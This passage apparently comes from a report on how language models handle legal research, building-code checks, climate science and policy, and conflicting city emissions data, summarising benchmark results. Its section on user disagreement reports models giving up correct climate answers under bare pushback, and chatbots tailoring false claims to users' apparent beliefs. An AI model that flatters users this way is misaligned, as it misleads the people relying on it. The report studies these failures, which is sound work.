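Commercial legal research tools are a strong test of whether retrieval prevents hallucination, because their owners have some of the best collections of law. In spring 2024, Magesh, Surani and colleagues put more than 200 questions about US law to three of these tools (*Hallucination-Free?*, 2024). They had publicly registered the questions in advance, so they could not pick the most damaging ones afterwards. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported it, a broader definition than invention alone.

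| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | 17% |

All three tools hallucinated less often than GPT-4 did without retrieval. When Ask Practical Law AI gave a proper answer, it was wrong nearly half the time (17 out of 37), compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI (17 out of 82). The two look equally safe in the last column only because Ask Practical Law AI so often failed to give a proper answer.

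Many of the errors involved real sources. Lexis+ AI described a Missouri law against unauthorised camping on state land, citing a case in which the state's supreme court had held that law unconstitutional. Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the software removes citations to overruled cases but leaves the claims in the answer. If so, this safeguard against bad law removes the citation that would let a reader discover the error. City assistants can fail in similar ways, as when New York City's business chatbot misstated the city's own rules.

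Later audits differ on how much has improved. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Hariri and colleagues, 2026) tested the features that Westlaw and LexisNexis sell for comparing the laws of all 50 US states. Its 1,647 yes/no questions tested extraction, specifically whether a state has a particular provision on unemployment insurance. Westlaw's tool got 58 percent right and Lexis+ AI got 64 percent, while answering yes to everything would have scored 50 percent. Westlaw's tool wrongly answered yes 596 times, and Lexis+ AI found only 29 percent of the provisions that existed. As with Choi's system, a planner can't tell a missed provision from a correct no.

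STARA, a research tool that some of the same team had helped develop, scored 83 percent. It keeps each provision together with its definitions and cross-references, so with Eastmere's code it would be more likely to connect the heat pump with the definition of a structure. When Afane and colleagues checked STARA's apparent errors against the statutes, many turned out to be omissions by the government lawyers who had compiled the official answers, and its score rose to 92 percent. They didn't make the same correction for the commercial tools, so only the 83 percent is comparable with those tools' 58 and 64 percent. Westlaw's tool was also at a disadvantage because it accepts only 300 characters, so the team had to shorten the background to each question.

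Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025) reports much better results. In July 2025, the company, which evaluates AI products, put 200 research questions from law firms to three legal AI products and ChatGPT. All four were about 80 percent accurate on the questions they answered. Their overall scores, which also counted the quality of the sources, were 74 to 78 percent, compared with 69 percent for lawyers working without AI. Evaluators did not know who had written each answer.

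These results are encouraging, and the people who would otherwise answer such questions also make mistakes. But the results probably overstate how well the industry's products perform, because companies volunteered their products and could withdraw them before publication. The questions also indicated which jurisdiction to search. On the 14 questions that involved more than one jurisdiction, scores were 14 points lower on average. Climate planners constantly face questions of this kind, since town, regional and national rules can all apply to the same building.

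*From Process to Evidence* (2026) sensibly cautions that each study of legal AI covers particular tools on particular tasks at one point in time. The tools of 2024 have since changed, but newer models may not have fixed every problem. *Commit or Abstain?* (Demir, 2026) reports that *Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) found no consistent decline in invented citations across eight generations of ChatGPT models.

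### Judging a project

Extraction is only part of the work of answering the homeowner in Eastmere. If a model got each of the five steps right 96 percent of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all five right in

$$0.96^5 \approx 0.82$$

of cases. The assumption of independence is crude, and a planner would probably do some of the steps, such as reading the map. But it shows why a high score on single rules doesn't carry over to whole decisions.

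Some developers build software that checks compliance in separate steps. *Towards an automated AI-based framework for floor plan compliance checks* (2026) describes a system in which one module extracts the rooms and measurements from a floor plan, another turns the regulations into machine-readable rules, and a third uses a language model to compare the two. A planner can see whether a wrong verdict came from a wrong measurement, a wrong rule or a wrong comparison. The third module still has to interpret, for instance when it decides whether the arrangement of rooms suits their intended use.

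Qiu and colleagues came closest to testing judgement. Besides the multiple-choice questions, they asked 100 open ones, some of which describe a project. In one, a restaurant for about 80 people has a glass main door that swings inward to keep the pavement clear, and the model has to decide whether this is acceptable and what to change. The door is not acceptable, because exit doors that serve more than 30 people must open in the direction of escape. The model has to recall this threshold, apply it to the restaurant, and suggest a remedy that also keeps the pavement clear.

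Architects and fire engineers graded the answers of five systems without knowing which model had written them. A fully accurate answer got 100 points, one that omitted critical information got 60, one with invented content got 30, and one that showed a fundamental misunderstanding got zero, so the average scores are not percentages of correct answers. Average accuracy scores ranged from 57 to 66, with Claude Opus 4.5 the highest, although four of the five systems had scored 80 percent or more on multiple-choice questions. Most answers had what the rubric called major issues.

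The drop from multiple choice can't all be due to judgement. The open questions offered no options to choose from, and some were about engineering methods instead of a particular building. The models also answered without access to the code, so a system with good retrieval might do better. But planners' questions don't come with options either, so 57 to 66 is a better guide to unaided advice on a project than 80 to 90.

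The models also scored higher for clarity than for accuracy. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 79 for clarity and 66 for accuracy. Qiu and colleagues also tried four standard automated measures that compare answers with a reference text. None correlated significantly with the experts' accuracy scores, so the measures could not replace the experts.

Qiu and colleagues excluded 32 of the 100 questions from their results because the experts disagreed so strongly on them. They note that even Hong Kong's Buildings Department may interpret the same provision in different ways. Such disagreement is rare when a code sets a decibel limit but common when it requires a "suitable" arrangement or an "adequate" margin. For rules worded that loosely, a model can at best set out the competing interpretations for the official who has to decide.

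## Tests of climate facts, figures and policy recommendations

Planners can't learn from a building code how much a measure will cut emissions, or which measure to choose. *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a study by UNESCO (the UN's education and science agency) and University College London (UCL), tested how well language models handle climate science and policy. UNESCO and UCL presented the results at the COP31 climate conference on 16 November 2026. According to Kitson's *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* (2026), the researchers put nine sets of climate and environmental questions, two of them written for the study, to up to 33 models. Most of the scores below come from Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The score for single policies comes from *ШІ може поширювати неправдиву інформацію про зміну клімату* (2026), published by the Ukrainian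 news site InternetUA.

| Task | Percent correct | Whose score |
|---|---|---|
| Answer textbook climate questions | 88–96 | Best models |
| Judge the effect of one policy | 94.5 | Best result |
| Judge whether evidence supports or contradicts a claim | 71–77 | Best models |
| Judge the combined effect of two policies | 33.8 | Average of the models |

A planner can expect a language model to write a good paragraph on why cities heat up faster than the countryside. Heath (2026) reports in *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* that climate scientists judged the models' longer explanations comparable to PhD-level work.

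The models did less well at weighing evidence. For example, a planner might want to claim that Eastmere's free buses cut car traffic, and have a survey in which bus trips rose by a fifth but nearly all the new passengers used to walk. The survey is evidence against the claim, although the rise in bus trips seems to support it. Even the best models got about a quarter of the evidence questions wrong. Guessing would have scored 50 percent if "supports" and "contradicts" were the only possible answers.

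### Two policies at once

The hardest task was to say whether two policies together would achieve more than, less than or the same as the sum of their separate effects. This question arises whenever planners add up the savings from the measures in a climate plan.

Suppose heating emits 100,000 tonnes a year in Eastmere. Insulation would cut the demand for heat by 30 percent, and heat pumps would cut the emissions from each unit of heat by 60 percent. On their own, the two measures would save 30,000 and 60,000 tonnes. But once the houses have insulation, the heat pumps have only 70,000 tonnes left to work on, and 60 percent of that is 42,000. Together the measures save 72,000 tonnes, which is less than the sum of 90,000. In general, two measures that cut the same emissions by the shares $a$ and $b$ achieve a combined cut of

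$$1-(1-a)(1-b) = a+b-ab.$$

A plan that simply adds the two savings promises 18,000 tonnes that the town will never see.

Electric cars and clean electricity, by contrast, save more together than the sum of their separate savings. In the wider inventory for Eastmere, the power stations that supply the town emit 120,000 tonnes. If the town's petrol cars emit 80,000 tonnes and electric ones would cause 50,000 at today's power stations, switching the cars alone saves 30,000. Clean electricity alone saves 120,000. Both together save 200,000, which is 50,000 more than the sum, because electric cars cause no emissions when they run on clean electricity. Other pairs, such as insulating houses and capturing methane from a landfill, hardly affect each other, so their savings can be added.

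The models averaged 33.8 percent on policy questions about pairs, where random guessing would have scored 33.3 percent. Even if all 656 policy questions had been about pairs, a single model guessing at random would usually have scored between 30 and 37 percent, so the half-point difference is not evidence that the models did better than chance.

An average near a third could come from a consistent bias as well as from random answers. If the three answers were equally common, a model that always answered "more" would get a third right. Policy documents often describe measures as complementary, and models may have learned to do the same. A planner could correct for such a bias more easily than for random error.

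The contrast with single policies is also smaller than it looks. The 94.5 percent on questions such as how a coal tax would affect global temperature by 2100 is the best result, whereas the 33.8 percent on pairs is an average, so some models may have done clearly better than chance on pairs. The single-policy questions were also probably easy, since a coal tax is unlikely to raise global temperature.

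### What a simulator can grade

The researchers took the correct answers to the policy questions from En-ROADS, a global simulator by Climate Interactive and the MIT Sloan School of Management. It calculates how policies and technologies change emissions, energy systems and warming. Nobody can observe the temperature in 2100, so it is hard to see where else the answers could have come from. Other benchmarks, such as *SimulRAG* (2025), also derive their reference answers from simulators. One of those used in *SimulRAG* models city traffic and estimates how closing main roads or shifting trips to bicycles would change travel times and CO₂ emissions.

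A "correct" answer therefore means one that agrees with En-ROADS. Like any simulator, it relies on assumptions about how people and markets respond to prices. If a modest tax drives out nearly all coal, a subsidy for solar power has little coal left to replace, and the two policies together achieve less than the sum of their separate effects. If coal users respond weakly to the tax, this overlap is smaller. A simulator with different assumptions could put some pairs of policies in a different category.

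Rounding can also introduce errors into the answer key. Suppose two policies lower warming by 0.14°C each on their own and by 0.26°C together, which is less than the sum of 0.28°C. Rounded to tenths of a degree, the separate effects are 0.1°C each and the combined effect is 0.3°C, which is more than the sum. The answer key therefore needs a sensible tolerance for small effects.

These problems lower the score even a competent analyst could reach, and it would be useful to know how climate modellers score on the same questions. But an analyst who understood how policies overlap should still do noticeably better than guessing, unless the answer key were very noisy. The result is good evidence that models, on average, don't predict how En-ROADS combines policies. It is weaker evidence about a town's own measures, because En-ROADS simulates the whole world.

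A planner can avoid much of the problem by having the model calculate instead of judge. Today's models can easily do the calculation for insulation and heat pumps if somebody gives them the figures and asks about overlap. For larger questions, the model can use a simulator such as GCAM, which links energy, water, land, climate and the economy. In the test environment *GCAM-Gym* (2026), an AI system proposes a climate policy, runs it in GCAM and uses the results to choose its next attempt. Failed attempts count towards its budget, so it can't try everything. The planner still has to know what the simulator assumes, but can look up those assumptions, unlike the ones behind a model's own judgment.

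### When the user disagrees

In another part of the study, the researchers disputed correct answers given by 15 models. According to Global Issues, they began with simple disagreement, then claimed to be experts, and finally presented made-up evidence. Every model changed some correct answers, and some models agreed that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points. Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten changed at the first disagreement.

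This tendency is called sycophancy. UNESCO attributes it to training that rewards agreement with users, according to EconoTimes' *UNESCO Study Finds AI Models Near Chance on Combined Climate Policies* (2026). That is plausible, since developers train models on people's ratings and people like to hear that they are right.

The "eight in ten" is the share of abandoned correct answers that the models gave up at the first objection. Kitson misreports it as the share of models that changed their responses. The models answered roughly 90 percent of neutral questions correctly, which is about 90 right answers in every 100 questions. A fall of 33 points leaves 57, and the models gave up about 26 of those 33 answers at the first objection. So "every model gave way" means that every model abandoned some of its correct answers, but on these figures the models kept well over half of them.

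Those 26 answers are still a serious problem for anyone who checks a model by asking "Are you sure?" If a planner objects once to each of the 100 answers, the model changes 36 of them, even if it corrects all ten of its mistakes, and 26 of those 36 were right. When the model backs down, its original answer was probably correct, but the planner has to open the source to find out.

A model should sometimes give way. A planner in Eastmere might object that the council lowered the noise limit for heat pumps in the spring, and the model would then be wrong to insist on the old limit. Because the researchers challenged only correct answers, their test can't distinguish a model that weighs objections from one that accepts anything. A better test would also challenge wrong answers and count how many the model corrects. Still, most of the changes came after a bare "I don't think that's right," which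 contains no new information.

The test also used some of the best-documented facts in science, such as the role of carbon dioxide in climate change. A model would probably abandon a less documented fact more readily, such as Eastmere's baseline year, which appears in only two PDFs.

Chatbots may adapt their answers to a user's apparent beliefs even when the user hasn't objected to an answer. The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025) describes a test in which the campaign group Global Witness asked chatbots climate questions while posing as users with different beliefs. Grok gave false information and conspiracy theories to a user who seemed to distrust science, and ChatGPT's answers were also inconsistent between users. A planner who writes "explain why 2019 is the right baseline" also tells the model which answer they want, so it is safer to ask "Which baseline year does section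 8 set?"

### The same question in Swahili

The researchers tested five of the models in 13 languages. Average accuracy was 88.6 percent in English and similar in Spanish, French and Portuguese, but it was 83.6 percent in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4 percent in Urdu and 78.3 percent in Swahili. On average, the models answered 21.7 percent of the questions wrong in Swahili, nearly twice the 11.4 percent in English.

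Heath reports that models were less reliable in languages with less online text. The number of speakers doesn't explain the pattern, since Hindi and Bengali have hundreds of millions of speakers. A planning office in East Africa could ask its questions in English and translate the answers, which might narrow the gap but would add translation errors. Residents who use a chatbot to understand a draft plan will mostly ask in their own language, so two people at the same consultation could get different answers about the same measure.

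### Figures without sources

Planners also need figures that aren't settled in textbooks, such as the emissions from a tonne of concrete or from heating with wood. These come from life-cycle assessment (LCA), which adds up the environmental effects of a product or fuel from raw material to disposal. In *An Expert-grounded benchmark of General Purpose LLMs in LCA*, Donaldson, Balaji and colleagues (2025) gave 22 LCA tasks to 11 models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, without access to documents or tools. Seventeen practitioners reviewed the answers without knowing which model had written them.

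The reviewers found inaccurate or misleading information in 37.2 percent of the answers. A single slip was enough, and reviewers could also mark an answer as misleading because of its explanation or layout. Donaldson and colleagues put the share with factual errors at around one in five, which is probably the better number for a planner to remember. (They analysed 168 reviews, but 37.2 percent doesn't correspond to any whole number out of 168. It does fit 73 out of 196, the total on one of their charts, so the figure seems to include reviews that they otherwise excluded. This makes almost no difference to the result.)

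Differences between the models are much less certain. The rates ranged from 25 percent for the three best models to 62.5 percent for DeepSeek-R1, but the survey displayed DeepSeek's intermediate reasoning as if it were part of the answer, which confused the reviewers. Gemma 3's rate of 55.5 percent appears to come from five of nine reviews, so few that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 27 to 81 percent. Very few answers had more than one reviewer, so nobody knows whether these experts would have disagreed as often as those in the Hong Kong fire safety test.

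In tasks that asked for references, some models invented up to 40 percent of them, but reviewers found no invented references from the Claude, Mistral, Nova and OpenAI models. Donaldson and colleagues conclude that these last models invent fewer than about 10 percent, reasoning that detecting a rate of $H$ takes at least $1/H$ references. If this means ten references are enough, it is too optimistic, because ruling out a rate of 10 percent takes about 30 references with none invented.

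These models date from early 2025 or before, and newer ones with access to a good database should do better. The tasks asked for short explanations and facts rather than long tables of emission figures, so neither the 37 percent nor the one-in-five figure measures how often the models get numbers wrong. The benchmark mainly shows that an unaided model can give a sound explanation and still make mistakes that a specialist would notice. Seven of the 11 models scored higher for explanation than for accuracy, and none reached an average of "good" for accuracy.

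A figure can mislead even when the model reports it accurately. Donaldson and colleagues cite published estimates for bioenergy that range from −56 to 163 grams of CO₂ equivalent per megajoule, depending on the system boundaries and the assumptions about soil. Suppose Eastmere's new heating plant burned wood and delivered 100 million megajoules a year. The town could claim to remove 5,600 tonnes of greenhouse gases a year under the lowest estimate, but would emit 16,300 tonnes under the highest. A model asked for "the emission factor of biomass" could give any figure in that range and cite a real study.

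### Which measures models recommend

Recommendations are harder to grade than facts because competent planners disagree about them. Researchers can still check whether models lean the same way across many questions. *How AI chatbots may be talking people out of climate action* (DeWeerdt, 2026) reports that, across 28,800 prompts, models were 7.5 times more likely to advise continuing a current course of action than changing it. If models gave only those two kinds of advice, about 88 percent of it favored continuing.

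A model can have good reason to prefer the status quo, since changing course costs money and a half-finished project is often worth finishing. Testers can expose a bias by swapping the starting points. In one prompt, Eastmere's schools have gas boilers and the council is considering heat pumps, and a second prompt reverses the two. If both prompts give the same costs and emissions and state what switching would cost, advice to keep the existing system both times needs a good explanation. The preference that DeWeerdt describes held even when the existing course was bad for the climate, so concern for the climate can't explain it.

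This lean matters most when a planner asks whether to keep or replace something. It may have less effect on a request for "ten measures that would cut emissions by 40 percent", which already assumes change. But a study in *Environmental Research Letters* found that chatbots favour incremental measures over more far-reaching ones, so the list may still consist mostly of modest changes.

Some of that caution suits a town, which can insulate its schools but has no power to tax coal. But a list of small measures may contain no false statement and still fall far short of the target. Eastmere has to cut its emissions by 100,000 tonnes a year from the 2019 level. Bicycle racks, LED street lights and an awareness campaign are all reasonable, but together they might save a few thousand tonnes. A reviewer who only checks each measure against its source will approve all three. To find the shortfall,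 the reviewer has to add up the savings, allow for overlap and compare the total with the target.

Even that check misses vague measures, such as the flood barriers "where necessary" in Roßtal. *Sci2Pol* (2025), which tests models on writing policy briefs from scientific papers, identifies vagueness as a weakness of the briefs. A measure such as "Promote energy-efficient buildings" has no quantity, date or responsible department, so the finance department can't budget for it.

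If a recommendation is too vague to check, a planner can ask the model for specifics. The model will usually provide them, such as insulating 400 council homes by 2030 to cut emissions by 900 tonnes a year, but both figures may have no source. A planner who asks for numbers should therefore give the model the town's housing data first, or ask it to leave blank whatever the data don't cover.

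## Comparisons of city emissions data, and how models handle conflicting sources

A town can have several correct emissions totals for the same year because they measure different things. A model that retrieves two of them has to identify that difference.

### One town, several totals

Every total depends on an accounting boundary. These invented figures for Eastmere in 2019 show how much each choice can matter:

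| What the inventory counts | Tonnes |
|---|---|
| Fuel burned inside the town | 400,000 |
| The same, without through traffic on the motorway | 365,000 |
| Fuel burned in the whole district, including the villages | 470,000 |
| Fuel burned inside the town, plus imported electricity | 520,000 |
| The same, plus methane from the landfill | 545,000 |
| Everything the residents consume, wherever it was made | 610,000 |

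The usual definitions of emissions scopes come from the Global Protocol for Community-Scale Greenhouse Gas Inventories (GPC), a standard that the World Resources Institute and the city networks C40 and ICLEI published in 2014. Scope 1 covers emissions from sources inside a geographic area that the city chooses. Scope 2 covers emissions from generating the grid electricity, heat, steam and cooling that the city uses. Scope 3 covers other emissions outside the area that result from activities inside it, such as methane from waste that the city sends to a landfill elsewhere.

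If Eastmere had its own power station, adding scopes 1 and 2 would count the emissions from its electricity twice, once where the station burns the fuel and once where residents use the power. The GPC prevents this by excluding emissions from power stations that feed the grid from a city's main reported total. Other inventories include those emissions and add only the emissions from imported electricity.

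Emissions labels can mislead because sources define them differently. *Under-reporting of greenhouse gas emissions in U.S. cities* (Gurney, Liang and colleagues, 2021) and *High-resolution Carbon Emissions Data for Chinese Cities* (Liu and Cai, 2018) use "scope 3" for the emissions from making the goods and services that a city imports. In practice, the GPC's scope 3 is much narrower, covering mostly waste, journeys across the city limits and losses in power lines.

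Counting goods where people use them is called consumption-based accounting:

$$\text{consumption} = \text{production} - \text{exports} + \text{imports},$$

where each term is the emissions from making the goods concerned. Mi, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Consumption-based emission accounting for Chinese cities*, calculated both totals for 13 cities in 2007. The industrial city of Shijiazhuang emitted 87 million tonnes by production and 47 million by consumption. Neither total is wrong, but one is nearly twice the other.

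"The city" can also mean different areas. A Chinese city is an administrative unit that includes a lot of farmland, as Liu and Cai point out, whereas a city in the United States or Europe is usually mostly built up. The definition of "industrial processes" varies too. *CO2 emission and socioeconomic inventories of Guangdong-Hong Kong-Macao Greater Bay Area* includes cement, lime, ammonia and coke used as a reducing agent, while the 2020 data in *Characterizing Carbon Emissions and the Associations with Socio-Economic Development in Chinese Cities* mainly cover cement, lime, steel and glass.

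### How far apart inventories are

Gurney and colleagues compared the inventories that 48 US cities had published with Vulcan, a research dataset that assigns fossil-fuel CO₂ to individual factories, roads and neighbourhoods. They first removed the mismatches they could see. If a city had left out its airport, for instance, they took the airport out of Vulcan's total too. For each city they then calculated

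$$\text{relative difference} = \frac{V-S}{(V+S)/2},$$

where $V$ is Vulcan's total and $S$ is the city's own.

The difference averaged 18.3 percent, with Vulcan higher, and 37 of the 48 cities reported lower emissions than Vulcan. Differences ranged from −145.5 percent, where a city reported more than six times Vulcan's total, to +63.5 percent, where a city reported about half of it. The average absolute difference was 29.1 percent.

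Two inventories can also agree on a total by chance. Detroit's total differed from Vulcan's by only 1.3 percent, but Vulcan's estimate was 28.5 percent lower for road traffic and 38.7 percent higher for buildings and industry. A planner who used Detroit's inventory to choose between a transport measure and a building measure would have little reason to suspect a problem.

Some of the difference between Vulcan's figures and the cities' own is clearly under-reporting, as the paper's title calls it. Many cities get their data from the gas utility and so miss the oil that buildings and factories burn. But Vulcan also includes through traffic, all ships in city waters, and aircraft up to 3,000 feet. A city that counts only traffic related to its own activity has chosen a different boundary, which isn't a mistake. Gurney and colleagues acknowledge that better documentation of the cities' boundaries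 could change the study's numbers. Vulcan is probably the better guide to the total amount of fuel burned, since in Indianapolis it came within 3 percent of an estimate from air measurements over three years.

The pattern differs in cities elsewhere. *CO2 emissions from C40 cities* compared the scope 1 emissions in 78 cities' GPC inventories with EDGAR, a global dataset that spreads national emissions over a map. EDGAR's totals averaged 25 percent below the cities' own (standard deviation 53 percent), and 70 percent below for African cities. The two sources still correlated well ($R^2$ of 0.80), mainly because big cities emit more than small ones in any dataset.

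Chinese planners depend heavily on research databases. When iGDP's *Behind the Data* (2024) reviewed the official national inventories, China had released them for only five years, the latest being 2014. *A city-level comparison of fossil-fuel and industry processes-induced CO2 emissions* compared eight inventories for the region around Beijing. The two that agreed best were CEADs, which relies on energy statistics, and CHRED, which also uses data on more than 1.5 million enterprises. Their correlation was 0.9, with a slope close to 1. Two others correlated almost as well with them, but with slopes of 0.5 to 0.7, so two cities that were 10 million tonnes apart in one inventory were typically only 5 to 7 million tonnes apart in another.

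The study used CEADs and CHRED as references partly because they agree. But both use provincial data where a city's own statistics are poor, so their agreement is not fully independent. They can also differ in which emissions they count. The CEADs data described in *An emissions-socioeconomic inventory of Chinese cities* leave out emissions from electricity generated elsewhere, while the CHRED totals for 2020 include them. CEADs also counts shipping for only some cities, according to *Near-real-time daily estimates of fossil fuel CO2 emissions from major high-emission cities*.

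Even specialists cannot always match emissions inventories by sector or year. *China daily CO2 emission estimates 2019-2025* (2026) compares its national totals with six other inventories and keeps the published totals wherever the sectors don't match. *Near-real-time estimates of daily CO2 emissions from 1500 cities worldwide* (2022) had to check its 2019 estimates against US county data from 2015 and city reports dated between 2010 and 2021, so some of the differences it found must reflect changes in emissions over time.

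### When the baseline and the progress report come from different sources

Analysts can be tempted to mix databases when one is missing data for some years. For example, CEADs has no 2017 figure for Shenzhen, Xi'an or Xiamen, according to *China's ambitious low-carbon goals require fostering city-level renewable energy transitions*, so an analyst who needs that year has to use another source.

Suppose a city has really cut its emissions by a share $c$, and that the source for the progress report gives totals $k$ times as high as the source for the baseline. The cut will then appear to be

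$$1-k(1-c).$$

Eastmere emitted 500,000 tonnes in 2010 and 400,000 in 2019, a cut of 20 percent. If the planner instead compares the 2010 figure with a 2019 figure that includes imported electricity, 520,000 tonnes, then $k$ is 1.3 and the comparison shows a 4 percent rise. For this pair of sources to show the required 40 percent cut, the town would have to cut its actual emissions by 54 percent.

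The opposite mix overstates the town's progress. Suppose power stations emitted 150,000 tonnes in 2010 to supply Eastmere, which makes the wider baseline 650,000. Comparing that with the narrow figure of 400,000 for 2019 gives an apparent cut of 38 percent, although either source used consistently shows 20 percent. The council could then announce that it had almost reached its target when it was only halfway there.

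A ratio of 1.3 is realistic. Gurney and colleagues found a gap of 26.9 percent for Indianapolis, which by their formula makes Vulcan's figure about 1.31 times the city's. Indianapolis aimed to cut its buildings' emissions by 20 percent between 2016 and 2025, and Gurney and colleagues argue that an underestimate this large will make it hard to tell whether the city succeeds.

I would expect less trouble if the city kept to one method, since an inventory that misses the same share of emissions every year still gives the right percentage cut. But the percentage will be wrong if the missing share changes. For example, if an inventory counts gas but not heating oil, every building that switches from oil to gas will appear to raise the city's emissions.

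### Ningbo's 220 million tonnes

Huang and colleagues' planning assistant put Ningbo's CO₂ emissions in 2023 at about 220 million tonnes, with about 65 percent from industry and 18 percent from transport. Huang and colleagues don't state the area, scope or database behind the figure.

Liu and Cai's table of 288 Chinese cities, based on CHRED, lists Ningbo's 2012 emissions as 87.72 million tonnes, all of them direct. The entry for imported electricity is zero, presumably because Ningbo's power stations generated at least as much as the city used. The assistant's figure is 2.5 times as high, a difference of 132 million tonnes.

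A narrower area would not explain why the later figure is higher, because Liu and Cai already count the whole administrative city and counting less of it would lower the total. Consumption-based accounting would probably lower it too, since Mi and colleagues found that making Ningbo's exports caused more emissions than making its imports, at least in 2007.

Shipping probably explains part of the gap. Transport's 18 percent share of the 220 million tonnes is about 40 million tonnes, or 4 tonnes for each of the 9.77 million residents that China Daily's *Ningbo* (2025) reports. That is a lot for cars, buses and lorries, but Ningbo shares the world's busiest cargo port with Zhoushan. Even without transport, 180 million tonnes would remain, twice the 2012 total.

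The way sources count electricity could explain more of the difference. Ningbo Development and Planning Research Institute's *Low Carbon Development in Ningbo* (2020) warned that electricity use was growing rapidly and indirect emissions were still rising. It ranks power stations first for direct emissions. Energy-intensive industry ranks first when indirect emissions are included, as it does in the assistant's report. But industry would also rank first in a direct inventory that classed power stations as industry. If the underlying database added emissions from all the electricity Ningbo uses to those from Ningbo's own power stations, it counted much of that electricity twice.

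The two figures are also eleven years apart. For growth alone to explain the gap, emissions would have had to rise by 8.7 percent a year, while the city's economy grew by 5.4 percent in 2024. Studies also disagree on whether emissions were rising. *High-resolution spatiotemporal dynamic simulation and driving force analysis of carbon emissions* (Cui, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) found a steady increase from 2013 to 2022. *Research on the spatiotemporal pattern changes of urban carbon sources and sinks* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found a peak in 2013 and slightly lower emissions afterwards.

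Growth, imported electricity and shipping could all have contributed, but the published information doesn't show how much each did. The assistant may also have misread its source. The figure of 22.5 tonnes per resident is high but not absurd for a city with ports and heavy industry.

Zhu and colleagues' abstract gives an implausible total of $7.70\times10^9$ tonnes for the 2013 peak. That is 79 percent of what Liu and Cai found for all 288 cities together in 2012, and nearly 800 tonnes per resident. The exponent should probably be 7, which would give 77 million tonnes, close to Liu and Cai's figure for Ningbo. Another exponent in the abstract must also be wrong. The stock of carbon in Ningbo's land first falls by $0.10\times10^9$ tonnes and then rises by $0.23\times10^9$, so the net gain should be about $1.3\times10^8$ tonnes, but the abstract gives $1.31\times10^7$.

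Errors like this are not rare. *Study on carbon emission reduction effect of institutional openness in China* gives Shanghai's annual emissions as about 1,901 thousand tonnes, less than a hundredth of Liu and Cai's figure of 257 million tonnes. Mi and colleagues in one place put the emissions from Xi'an's imports at 34 billion tonnes, four times China's total from burning fuel in 2013. A RAG system that retrieved any of these sentences could repeat the error faithfully and cite a real source for it.

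### What models do with documents that disagree

In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) tested how models handle conflicting sources. The team, mostly from Google, collected 458 questions with about nine web pages each, and human experts labelled how the pages disagreed. The right response depends on the kind of disagreement, so the team also defined a good answer for each kind. The table gives the results for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Flash in its reasoning mode, and adds examples from city emissions.

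| Kind of disagreement | Example from city emissions | Good answer | Share of answers that fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | The same total, rounded differently | Gives the total | 78% |
| Compatible answers to different questions | Totals with and without imported electricity | Gives both and explains | 83% |
| Outdated or false source | A total since revised, or a wrong unit | Gives the current, correct total | 74% |
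| Conflicting opinions or findings | Two studies that disagree on the same boundary | Presents the dispute neutrally | 36% |

When the model failed on conflicting findings, it presented only one side or heavily favored one. When sources gave compatible answers, it often reported just one. When sources were outdated, it tended to hedge between the old and new figures, and it sometimes hedged when there was no conflict.

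Across the six model versions, 59 to 68 percent of answers handled the disagreement between sources in a way that suited its kind. The cited pages supported at least 90 percent of the factual sentences, so a planner who checked the citations would find few problems. Models went wrong partly because they misjudged the kind of disagreement. They named it correctly 53 to 65 percent of the time when asked. Telling them the kind raised the share of suitable answers by 24 percentage points on average. Having them work it out first raised the share by 9 points, but made the best model slightly worse on questions without conflict.

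The 83 percent for compatible answers is encouraging, since most conflicts between city inventories are of this kind. But the questions weren't about emissions, and the researchers took care to supply enough text. They had noticed that search snippets gave several different years for the question "When did Toyota first come?", and only the full articles showed that the years belonged to different events, such as the founding of a division or the first car. An emissions total in a table, cut off from the footnote that defines its scope, puts a model in the position of someone reading only the snippets. (Gemini 2.5 Flash also did the grading, including of its own answers, though it agreed with human graders on 89 percent of a sample.)

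*Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Conflicting Evidence* (Wang, Prasad and colleagues, 2025) introduces a harder test called RAMDocs. Each of its 500 questions has one to three valid answers, because a name such as Michael Jordan can refer to more than one person. The documents given to the model may also include irrelevant pages and pages in which the researchers replaced the right answer with a false one. A model must give every valid answer and no false one to score on a question. With ordinary RAG, the best of three models did this on 32.6 percent of questions.

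The team then tried a debate. Each document went to a separate copy of the model, the copies argued for up to three rounds, and another call to the model combined their answers. This raised the best score only to 34.4 percent, under strict scoring that gave no credit to a model that found two of three valid answers. The results look better with partial credit, but roughly three in ten of the answers the debate produced were still wrong.

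A more worrying result for planners is that ordinary RAG increasingly dropped a valid answer supported by one document as the number supporting another valid answer rose to three. Its score fell by up to 8 percent. When the researchers added up to three documents with the same false answer, the score fell by 46 percent.

In Eastmere, the investment plan, the heating plant's permit and the bylaw now all give the wrong baseline year, 2019, because they copied the same mistake. Only section 8 of the Climate Act gives the correct year, 2010. A model that retrieves all four documents will find three that agree on the wrong year. Planners should check how many of the agreeing documents share a source before they treat agreement as confirmation.

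Better designs may help less than their first results suggest. *X-MADAM-RAG* (2026) adapts RAMDocs to conflicts between Chinese and English documents, which a planner in Ningbo would meet constantly. Its system extracts an answer from each document, groups the answers by fixed rules and combines them. The system beat a single call to a model on the original test, but a simple program that only looked for set phrases got a perfect score, so the documents were evidently too formulaic. After the researchers rewrote them in more natural language, the system did worse than the single call.

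Wang and Cattan tested models from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones would presumably score higher. The 24-point gain is probably the more durable finding, because it came from information that the documents hadn't made clear. A newer model still can't determine whether a total includes imported electricity if that information isn't in anything it retrieves.

### A record for every figure

The practical remedy is to store each figure with the details that someone would need to compare it. Seven fields cover most of the conflicts described so far. Here they are for the two Ningbo totals:

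| Field | Liu and Cai | Huang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Value | 87.72 | About 220 |
| Unit | Million tonnes of CO₂ | Million tonnes of CO₂ |
| Year | 2012 | 2023 |
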